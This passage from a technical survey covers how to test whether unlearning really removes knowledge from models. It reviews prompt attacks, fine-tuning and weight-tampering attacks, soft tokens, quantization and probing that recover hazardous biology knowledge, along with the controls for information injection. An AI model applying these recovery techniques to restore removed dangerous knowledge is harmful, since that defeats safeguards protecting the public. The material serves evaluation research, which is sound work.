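No tester can try every prompt, so it would help if retraining set an upper limit on what prompts could extract. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology. They ran five attacks that search for effective prompts and six tampering attacks, which alter the weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for four of the methods, and a score for conversational quality before any attack.

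| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering recovered nearly all the knowledge that representation rerouting had seemed to remove. This method, which turns the activations on dangerous text away from their original direction, looks almost perfect when tested only with prompts. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. TAR resisted tampering, but its models could barely hold a conversation.

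Che and colleagues ran two fine-tuning attacks that trained 65 models on biology text, one adjusting all the weights and the other training a small add-on to them. The better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat an undisclosed prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. Retraining therefore gives a good, cautious estimate of what prompts can recover, but not a strict limit, because the undisclosed attack recovered more from the other five models. All 65 models descend from a single original, so the pattern may differ in other models.

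### What methods from 2026 achieve

The results from 2024 describe methods that researchers have since improved on. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran Deeb and Roger's test on newer methods with Llama-3.1-8B. The best combination across the three sets of questions kept accuracy close to guessing even after retraining:

| Questions | Original model | RMU, before and after retraining | Best combination, before and after retraining |
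|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Historical dates | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

The combination also lowered MMLU scores only slightly, from 65.1 per cent for the original model to between 63.8 and 64.7 per cent, while RMU lowered them to as little as 45.5 per cent.

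Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by the directions in which unlearning moves the activations. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions that many texts share, and only slightly along many others that are more specific to particular texts. Older methods mostly change the shared directions. Retraining on some of the facts reverses those changes, and because the directions are shared, the held-out facts return too. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining undoes along one direction is roughly

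1 − exp(−c σ² t),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has undone 90 per cent of the change along the first, it has undone only about 2 per cent along the second. The new method, minor component unlearning, therefore leaves the high-variance directions out of its training objective and works on the rest.

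This is real progress against attackers who retrain a model, but it is harder to interpret as evidence of removal because the method, by design, places its changes where retraining has trouble reaching them. Deeb and Roger warned that their test might miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, and changes specific to individual texts come closer to that case than a single general habit does. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreak prompts to future work.

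Other results are mixed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that retraining on 60 forget-set samples brought an NPO model back to 63 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, but a hardened version to only 36 per cent. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), a variant of NPO stayed close throughout retraining to a model trained only on retained data. The method in *BLADE* (2026) has excellent ordinary scores on TOFU but still does worse when the model is retrained on the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that RMU models regained 27 percentage points, and cautions that a model can seem to resist retraining because unlearning has wrecked it.

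A model's resistance to retraining can also completely fail to show whether it lacks the information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a model that has never seen a dataset can learn it in one training step. By contrast, the method in *DETER* (2026) suppresses a subject during the original training, and its models were harder to teach medical text than models whose developers had filtered that subject out of the training data. Knowledge can thus return quickly because the material is easy to learn, or slowly because the model is unusually hard to teach.

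### When retraining recovers nothing

A relearning test may fail because it used the wrong settings. When Deeb and Roger tried theirs on RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, they had to search much more widely than usual through learning rates and training lengths. With the right settings, the model did as well as the original model after fine-tuning. Retraining for too long can also lower the success rate, as it did in one of Hu and colleagues' experiments on TOFU when they continued beyond 40 steps. The result can also depend on the format of the questions. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences about the same material.

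In other cases the knowledge is intact, but ordinary retraining is a poor way to reach it. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) shows this with image classifiers that had forgotten a whole class of pictures. Ordinary retraining on a few forgotten images largely failed to bring the class back. Most of the layers in such a classifier turn an image into a list of features, and a final layer compares those features with a set of weights for each class. Ha and colleagues suspected that the features were still good and that unlearning had mainly damaged the comparison.

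They took five images of the forgotten class, computed the features of each, and averaged them:

p = (1/5) (φ(x₁) + … + φ(x₅)),

where φ(x) is the list of features for image x. They blended this average, the prototype, into the final layer's weights for the forgotten class and left the rest of the network alone. One unlearning method, Boundary Expand, had cut accuracy on the class from 100 per cent to zero, and the prototype raised it to 99.98 per cent. With another, SalUn, accuracy went from zero to 95.34 per cent. Accuracy on the other classes fell by no more than about one percentage point. The features had survived almost untouched, and a tester who relied on ordinary retraining would have recorded a false pass.

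Five images can also teach a network something new. A classifier retrained without the class reached 58.7 per cent after the same treatment, because features learned from other pictures are useful for unfamiliar ones too. Only a score well above that points to leftover knowledge of the class. Six of the nine existing methods that Ha and colleagues tested scored higher, from 64 per cent to almost 100. Their own method, Spotter, scatters the features of the forgotten images so that no useful average remains. Its stronger setting held accuracy to 0.24 per cent, which is excellent protection against this attack but far below the score of the retrained classifier.

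## When a test recovers knowledge, did it find it or put it there?

In a test by Ha and colleagues, five images raised a classifier's accuracy to 58.7 per cent on a class it had never seen. The test had supplied some of the knowledge it appeared to recover. This problem, called information injection, is the main cause of false fails. The tester concludes that the knowledge survived unlearning, when the model learned it during the test.

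Retraining a model on the forget set injects knowledge because the set contains the facts being tested. But injection can also happen when the retraining material is about people outside the forget set, when the tester changes only the prompt, and even when the tester uses no data at all. A test can also raise the score without injecting the facts themselves, by teaching the model a pattern that makes them easier to guess or by making it better at multiple-choice questions.

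### Training on other questions

Feng and colleagues generated 2,000 TOFU questions, ten for each author in the dataset, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy rose on other TOFU questions, although Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU and so had no knowledge of it to recover. The same improvement in an unlearned model would look like recovered knowledge.

Their explanation is that the invented authors share patterns. A simpler one is that the training and held-out questions were about some of the same authors. The paper treats every question as if it were about a different person, and it does not say whether all ten questions about an author stayed on the same side of the split. If the 500 training questions were a random sample, about 94 per cent of the authors would have appeared in at least one of them, and an author's birthplace is a good clue to the language of their books.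 Phi-1.5 may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. None of these explanations involves leftover knowledge, so the warning holds whichever is right. It applies less to Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, because one birthday gives no clue to another.

The format of the retraining material matters too. Feng and colleagues took two models that had unlearned WMDP biology, one from multiple-choice questions using NPO and the other from running text using RMU, and retrained each on permitted biology in both formats. The models tended to need fewer samples to regain their accuracy when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. A tester who doesn't know which format the developers used for unlearning may therefore choose the wrong one and record a false pass.

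### How much can a prompt contain?

Feng and colleagues suggest that a prompt might teach a model something even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Their example is Enhanced GCG, an attack by Łucki and colleagues that searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before a question. Łucki and colleagues fitted the string on fewer than ten questions, and it raised accuracy on the whole WMDP biology set to nearly 55 per cent.

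Feng and colleagues compared the information in those answers with the information that such a prefix can hold. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and picking one token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes roughly 15 bits:

answers: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

prefix: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prefix is therefore just large enough to contain the answers even by the first line's count, which makes no allowance for guessing. If the prefix supplied 40 per cent of the answers and the model guessed the rest, the model would also score 55 per cent, and those answers take up only 1,040 bits. With the most efficient coding possible, about 380 bits would be enough for the same score.

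Although the prefix has room for the answers, the search may not have put them there. The search used the answers to fewer than ten questions, which is less than 20 bits, so any other answers in the prefix must have come from the unlearned model or the original model. If they came from the unlearned model, the knowledge had survived and the test was right. They could in principle have come from the original model, because Enhanced GCG favours prefixes that bring the unlearned model's activations close to the original's. But that knowledge would have had to pass through a handful of questions, so it is unlikely to have included hundreds of unrelated answers.

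A prefix could more plausibly bias how the model chooses answers. If the longest option is often correct, a prefix that made the model favour long options would raise its score without containing any facts about biology.

To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test itself until it had overfitted (learned those particular questions by heart). They used seven of the questions to fit a prefix to this copy, then put the prefix in front of the questions for the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, or by roughly 177 correct answers.

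No unlearning had been applied to the original model, so a prefix can evidently produce a large gain even when there is no failed unlearning to expose. That is a good reason to distrust a raw score after this kind of attack. Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the prefix injected knowledge is less certain. A model with only a billion parameters may contain more biology knowledge than its multiple-choice score reflects, and the prefix may have helped it use that knowledge.

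Fitting a second prefix to the original model with the same seven questions would help settle this. If that prefix worked equally well, the overfitted copy would have contributed nothing. A stricter version would use random facts, such as invented birth years, that the original model can only guess. Any real improvement on facts left out of the fitting would then have to come from the prefix. Feng and colleagues report neither control.

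### Letters and written answers

The same model can pass or fail depending on how the tester reads its answers. In letter scoring, the model sees the question with four lettered options, and its answer is whichever of A, B, C and D it makes most probable as the next token. In text scoring, the letters play no part. The answer is the option a whose words have the highest average log-probability after the question q:

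(1/|a|) log P(a | q),

where |a| is the option's length in tokens. The tester can also let the model write freely and check what it wrote.

Using an Enhanced GCG prefix, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9 per cent accuracy on WMDP biology when they scored the model's answer letters and 26.3 per cent when they scored its written answers. Retraining produced a similar gap, returning accuracy to about its original level under letter scoring but not under text scoring, particularly for NPO models.

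The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores may mean that these attacks mostly teach a model to pick letters, but partial knowledge could produce the same gap. People, too, can recognise an answer in a list that they could not have produced unprompted.

Better evidence comes from models that never had much of the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They then attacked the models by adding changes to the activations, which they had optimised on 32 questions. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed on cloze questions, where the model must complete the answer without seeing any options. They suspect that the attacked models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, a tester who used only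 multiple-choice questions would have reported hidden knowledge of dangerous biology in models that mostly lacked it.

The answer format can reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods. Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that would make a model answer each of 100 questions correctly. When the model only had to prefer the right letter to the other three, the search succeeded slightly less often after NPO or RMU than on the original model. When the model had to write out the answer, the search succeeded less often after RMU but more often after NPO. They therefore recommend reporting leakage separately for each format.

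They also want testers to declare an injection budget, a limit on how much information a test may feed into the model. One existing measure, the adversarial compression ratio, has something like this built in:

ratio = length of the answer / length of the shortest prompt that produces it.

A ratio above 1 means more tokens come out than went in. For WMDP biology, the median was 2.50 in the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. Feng and colleagues regard a high ratio as strong evidence that the information is present and a low one as inconclusive. But a guessable answer can also have a high ratio, because a model needs little help to produce it.

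### Input vectors that can produce any text

Injection has been demonstrated for soft tokens but is only suspected for ordinary prompts. A soft token is a vector that the tester feeds into the model in place of a word. It doesn't have to match any entry in the vocabulary, so the tester can adjust its numbers freely until the model produces a chosen text.

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this on TOFU with two Llama models and seven unlearning methods. For each question, they appended a soft token, trained it for up to 3,000 steps to make the known answer likely, and doubled the number of soft tokens if that failed. The table gives the average number of soft tokens they needed for some of the models.

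| State of the model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned by NPO | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Trained to refuse | 3.40 | 3.33 |

About three vectors were enough to draw out an answer, whether the model had learned it, unlearned it or never seen it. The number needed varied so much between questions that a small real difference between the models could have gone unnoticed, but a test of unlearning has to distinguish them clearly. With up to 10,000 steps, Chen and colleagues could draw out every answer with one or two vectors.

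They then replaced the answers with random strings of characters, which the model could not have memorised or predicted from a pattern. One vector was enough to reproduce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A string of 150 characters drawn from a set of 94 contains about 980 bits. A vector in these models has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can hold about 65,000 bits, whereas an ordinary token holds about 15. Here the vectors must have held the answers, because the random strings could not have come from anywhere else.

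The test is flawed because it fits the vectors to each answer separately. The tester has to know the answer beforehand, and training writes it into the input. Fitting the vectors on some questions and testing them on others would keep training from writing in the test answers, although the vectors could still teach the model a general trick, as O'Brien and colleagues' attack on activations probably did.

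### Running the same test on a reference model

To avoid counting knowledge that the test itself injected, testers should run the same test on a reference model, which Gupta and colleagues did not do in their pressure test, and count only what the unlearned model recovers beyond the reference. They should also test the model as it was before unlearning, to check that the test can detect the knowledge when it is present. In Chen and colleagues' results, even the fine-tuned models, which certainly knew the answers, show no excess over the models that never saw TOFU. The test therefore cannot detect that knowledge, so the lack of excess in the unlearned models is not evidence that unlearning worked.

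Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, compared relearning with a reference model in image generators. They made one generator forget the handwritten digit 1, from the MNIST collection, and another forget male faces, from the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. They then trained each on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps, and did the same with generators that had never seen the forgotten class. They counted how many of the generated images belonged to that class before and after, and calculated

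R = change in the unlearned generator / change in the reference generator.

An R of 1 means that the forgotten class returned no faster than the model would have learned a new class. On CelebA, R was between 1.33 and 1.53 for the four methods tested, so the male faces returned faster than in the reference generator. On MNIST, R was between 0 and 0.32 for six methods, including the same four. Resistance to relearning evidently depends on the data as well as the method, so a good result on one dataset may not hold on another.

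A generator that matched the reference, which had never seen the digit, would score 1. Mandal and Gottwald interpret the low MNIST values as a sign that the generators had forgotten the digit, but a score of 0.3 means that the generator was harder to teach than the reference, which could be due to damage or continued suppression. The method that scored 0, plain gradient ascent, had left the generator producing unrecognisable images.

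Each of the four CelebA values comes from a single run with 128 generated images, and all four use the same reference run as their denominator. If that reference run happened to learn slowly, all four values would be too high, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Models built without the knowledge

Testers rarely have a reference model for real knowledge such as virology, but some researchers have built models that lack a particular kind of knowledge, mainly as a safety measure. These models also show what happens when someone tries to train the missing knowledge into them.

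O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens. They first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. In one version of the filter, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. The stricter version removed them all, which amounted to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering did not harm the models' general abilities. When they then trained the filtered models on dangerous biology, the models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

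A second experiment is more useful for judging relearning tests. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopedia articles, and the models' scores on WMDP biology did not change. When they gave the same training to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, the approach that includes representation rerouting, the protection quickly failed. Since the articles taught the filtered models none of the biology, they cannot have taught it to the unfiltered models, which must already have had the knowledge they recovered.

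The filtered models also answered many biology questions correctly when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A tester who overlooked the passage would wrongly conclude that the models already knew the answers.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much text a model needs to relearn a removed subject. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of each layer (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons) for the subject they plan to remove. Training on text labelled as biology can change only the reserved part. Afterwards the researchers set that part to zero.

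They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia in this way and compared it with two models trained on filtered data and a third unlearned with RMU. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained all four on a mixture of biology and other articles until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

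| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

All four models eventually recovered the knowledge, so recovery means little unless we also know how much text it took. The original training included roughly 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology articles. The filtered models needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up, and the RMU model needed less than a tenth.

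The masked model's resistance to relearning biology was partly due to its being slightly worse at general text. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to make them equally weak in general. In that comparison, the later part of the masked model's relearning looked like that of the weakly filtered model.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every MLP block. The output of the enlarged block is

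h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the shared core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if a module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core always stays on. In a model with 800 million parameters, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module switched off, the model was about as ignorant of the subject as one trained on filtered data.

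Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the shared weights as frozen while the model learns from such text. But in the 800-million-parameter experiment, they also learned from about half of the batches. The design therefore did not guarantee removal, and Roland and colleagues had to test for it. They retrained each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, whereas most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, disappeared. GRAM stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But O'Brien and colleagues' largest retraining run used about 600 times as many tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover some of the knowledge with much more data. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used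 GRAM in its production models.

The GRAM experiments also show why a reference model's score has to be measured, not assumed to be zero. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a text equally well. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a filtered model that had read no stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, because predicting such a story depends mostly on knowing ordinary English.

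A filtered model may also know more than its builders intended. When half the training data had no subject labels, the filtered model scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. A tester who used that filtered model as the baseline for a model without the knowledge would underestimate how much an unlearned model still knew.

### Tests that supply no data

Another way to avoid injection is to give the model nothing to learn from. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues introduced an early test of this kind in *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (2024), and Chen and colleagues list it among the methods that have recovered forgotten knowledge. The tester only rounds the unlearned model's weights, for example to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values for each weight. People often do this to make a model smaller.

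Rounding can undo unlearning because many methods change each weight only slightly. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.08, and each is rounded to the nearest of sixteen evenly spaced values, which are about 0.0107 apart. If unlearning moved a weight by 0.0005, the old and new weights have roughly a 95 per cent chance of rounding to the same value. Rounding the unlearned model then gives most of the weights the same values as rounding the original model would.

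Plain rounding follows the same rule whatever the model was supposed to forget, so it cannot add a fact to the weights. If a rounded model gives an answer that nobody could guess, the fact was still in the weights after unlearning. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because an unlearning method can pass the test by making larger changes to the weights, whether or not those changes remove anything.

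Even a test that uses no real data can teach a model something, as Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) found with image classifiers in *Source-Free Class Relearning*. They generated random lists of features and let the classifier's final layer assign each one to a class. They kept the most confident cases as examples of the retained classes, relabelled the least confident as the forgotten class, and trained the final layer on both. The idea is that if unlearning has only shifted the boundaries between classes, the forgotten class may still occupy a region near them.

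The table shows average accuracy on the forgotten class after this treatment for four of the ten unlearning methods tested, using classifiers trained on three image collections. Before the treatment, each of these averages was below 4 per cent.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the class | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |
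| DELETE | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| Finetune | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

Classifiers that had never seen the class went from zero to between 33 and 47 per cent accuracy on it, although their accuracy on the other classes fell by three to eight points. Features learned from other pictures evidently helped, as in Ha and colleagues' test. SCRUB's 33.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 is almost exactly what a classifier that never saw the class achieves, but without this comparison it would look like a clear failure of unlearning. Bad Teacher's 96.2 per cent is far more than the test alone can account for.

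The results of this comparison also vary between collections. On CIFAR-10, eight of the ten methods had a higher average than the classifiers that never saw the class, but on TinyImageNet only two did. Dehghani and colleagues emphasise the worst case, meaning the largest excess for any single class, and by that measure all ten methods did worse than the reference on all three collections. The largest of several noisy differences will usually be above zero even when there is no difference on average, so the averages are a safer guide to how a method generally performs.

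## Can a probe show that information has left the activations?

Prompting and retraining test a model through its answers. A probe is instead a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the model's activations, so it is directly relevant to the third level of success, at which nobody can read "Kotka" off the residual stream. If a probe succeeds on a fair test, the information is there, although the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may be gone, or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

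### How researchers train a probe

Most probes are linear. If h is the activation at one token and one layer, the probe computes

P(property) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability and training sets w and b. The language model itself stays unchanged. *LUMOS* (2026) gives a typical recipe for factual knowledge. The model reads each question twice, once followed by a correct answer and once by an incorrect one, and the researchers record the activation at the last token. They train a separate probe for each layer to tell the two cases apart, choose the best layer on a development set, and then score that probe on new questions.

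A linear probe can score low even when the information is still in the activations, because a weighted sum may be too simple to extract it. It can also score high on a property that no later layer uses, or because it learned the task from its own training examples. A small neural network can extract more than a linear probe, but it is also better at learning the task by itself.

### Controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to classify words into 45 parts of speech using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict those labels. A probe can only do well on this second task by memorising each word's label.

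| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the large network does almost as well on nonsense labels, so its 97.3 per cent on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo.

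*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control's random labels drops substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the control partly measures how clearly the activations identify each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike real language because it gives a word the same label every time, while the part of speech of a word like "love" depends on the sentence.

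Testing on new examples is essential, because a linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers can fit almost any set of labels on up to 4,097 examples. In an extreme case, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained eight small models to memorise one secret each, then tried to make them unlearn it. Four of the models stopped producing the secret, but the probe scored a perfect 1.000 on all eight. The paper calls the probe saturated by construction, because it had only one memorised example to separate from the rest.

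A stricter control is to leave whole topics out of the probe's training data. For example, a tester could train a probe to recognise an author's home country using only retained authors, then apply it to Ilse Varrand. The probe learned nothing about her in training, so a correct result must come from the model's activations or a lucky guess. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with an artificial grammar, fitting the probe on rules the model was meant to keep and testing it on deleted ones. A low score is still ambiguous because the model may encode the deleted material in a different form.

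Testers also need to know how well a probe would score on a model without the knowledge. An untrained model gives a rough minimum, since even random weights pass on some information about the words in the input. For unlearning, a better comparison is the reference model, which is retrained without the forgotten data. In the image classifiers of *Erased, but Not Gone*, a probe identified the forgotten class 98.2 per cent of the time in the original model and 45.1 per cent in the retrained one. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), the retrained model scored 83.3 per cent on the CIFAR-10 images. A score of 80 per cent after unlearning would therefore suggest leftover knowledge in the first experiment but none in the second.

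### Removing what a probe can read

Researchers can also use probes to remove information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe and then deletes the direction w that it relies on:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

Now w · h′ is zero for every input, so this probe is useless. A new probe can often find another direction that works, so INLP trains one on the cleaned activations, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common class. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on vectors for words with strong male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 per cent.

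Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether a model needs the information a probe can detect. They removed information about grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words within a sentence, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time.

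| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with 85.1 per cent accuracy (guessing would give 59.3), yet removing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt the predictions. The result applies to BERT's final step when it can see the word it has to predict. When they masked the word, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-start information lowered prediction accuracy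 by 0.8 percentage points.

The table also shows how blunt INLP is. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing 585 random ones was enough to ruin many predictions.

### The LEACE theorem

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated probing with a single formula. It rests on a theorem about linear predictors, which compute b + Ax from an activation x. The theorem says that no linear predictor of the class has a lower expected loss than the best constant one, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean activation:

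E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i.

Here X is the activation and Z is the class. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for an average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. The usual training losses for linear probes are convex.

If all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can beat a constant. Because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss of its average prediction. For a linear predictor, the average prediction is the prediction at the class mean, which is the same for every class when the means are equal. Always making that prediction therefore does at least as well. Belrose and colleagues also show the converse for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. If a constant is optimal, the class means must be equal.

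LEACE makes the means equal with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

The parts work from right to left:

- x − μ is the activation's difference from the overall mean μ.
- W whitens this difference, which means that it rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
- P keeps only the directions in which the whitened activations correlate with the class, and sets the rest to zero.
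- W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

With two classes, the formula simplifies. If δ is the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed invertible), then

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

LEACE moves each activation parallel to the line between the two class means, by amounts that on average make the means equal. Of all the affine maps (linear maps plus a constant shift) that make the means equal, it changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

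To remove 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left some information that a linear probe could detect. LEACE changes the activations little enough to be applied at every layer in turn, as Belrose and colleagues did with parts of speech in LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so a researcher using that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on linear part-of-speech information.

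### Four points that defeat the guarantee

The LEACE guarantee is exact but narrow. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, x and y, and each class has two equally common points:

class A: (1, 1) and (−1, −1)

class B: (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the theorem's condition holds and LEACE leaves the points where they are. But the product xy is 1 for every point in class A and −1 for every point in class B, so a probe that can multiply the coordinates separates the classes perfectly. A later MLP block could do the same because it is nonlinear, so the model could still use the information.

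Even a linear rule does better than chance. The rule "class A if x + y is greater than 1" gets three of the four points right and only misclassifies (−1, −1). This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns loss and not accuracy. Suppose the target is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the predictor is c(x + y − 1) with c positive. Its outputs are c at (1, 1), −3c at (−1, −1) and −c at both points of class B, so the mean squared error is

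(3(1 − c)² + (1 + 3c)²) / 4 = 1 + 3c².

The best constant prediction is zero, with an error of 1. Any positive c does worse, because the one bad mistake outweighs the small gains on the other three points. Accuracy does not reflect this, because it counts every mistake equally. Ravfogel and colleagues define successful removal by accuracy, so by their definition removal fails on these four points. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that equal means do not guarantee a chance-level AUROC for every linear probe. AUROC is a common probe score that gives the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one.

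The guarantee can also fail for part of the data. Among the points with x = 1, y alone separates the classes. Ravfogel and colleagues warn of the same problem with biographies, where a probe may be unable to predict gender across all professions but able to predict it among nurses. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every nonlinear probe is infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, since a model could in principle encode a property with a cipher.

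### When the probe picks the wrong direction

Methods that use a probe to find the information can remove the wrong thing. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the property has its own feature that predicts it perfectly.

In their example, a classifier predicts people's professions from two features, one for profession and one for gender. A researcher trains a probe to predict gender. The gender feature alone is enough to do this, but training also favours a wide margin between the two groups. If profession correlates with gender among the cases nearest the boundary, tilting the probe towards profession widens the margin. INLP then deletes the tilted direction, which removes some information about profession and leaves some about gender. Further rounds of INLP can destroy both features.

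Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that could not have been using the unwanted property, because its value never varied in their training data. One classifier detected number words in sentences, and the researchers used INLP to remove sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, so an amnesic probing study would have wrongly concluded that the original classifier relied on length. Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In one case, when accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal.

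Removing random directions does not control for this, because random directions have no particular correlation with the task. A second control, used by Elazar and colleagues, helps somewhat. They gave BERT the removed labels back, retrained its final step, and checked whether its predictions recovered. Accuracy rose from 12.3 to 92.7 per cent for detailed parts of speech, but only from 7.1 to 73.8 per cent for grammatical dependencies, where the removal had evidently removed other information too.

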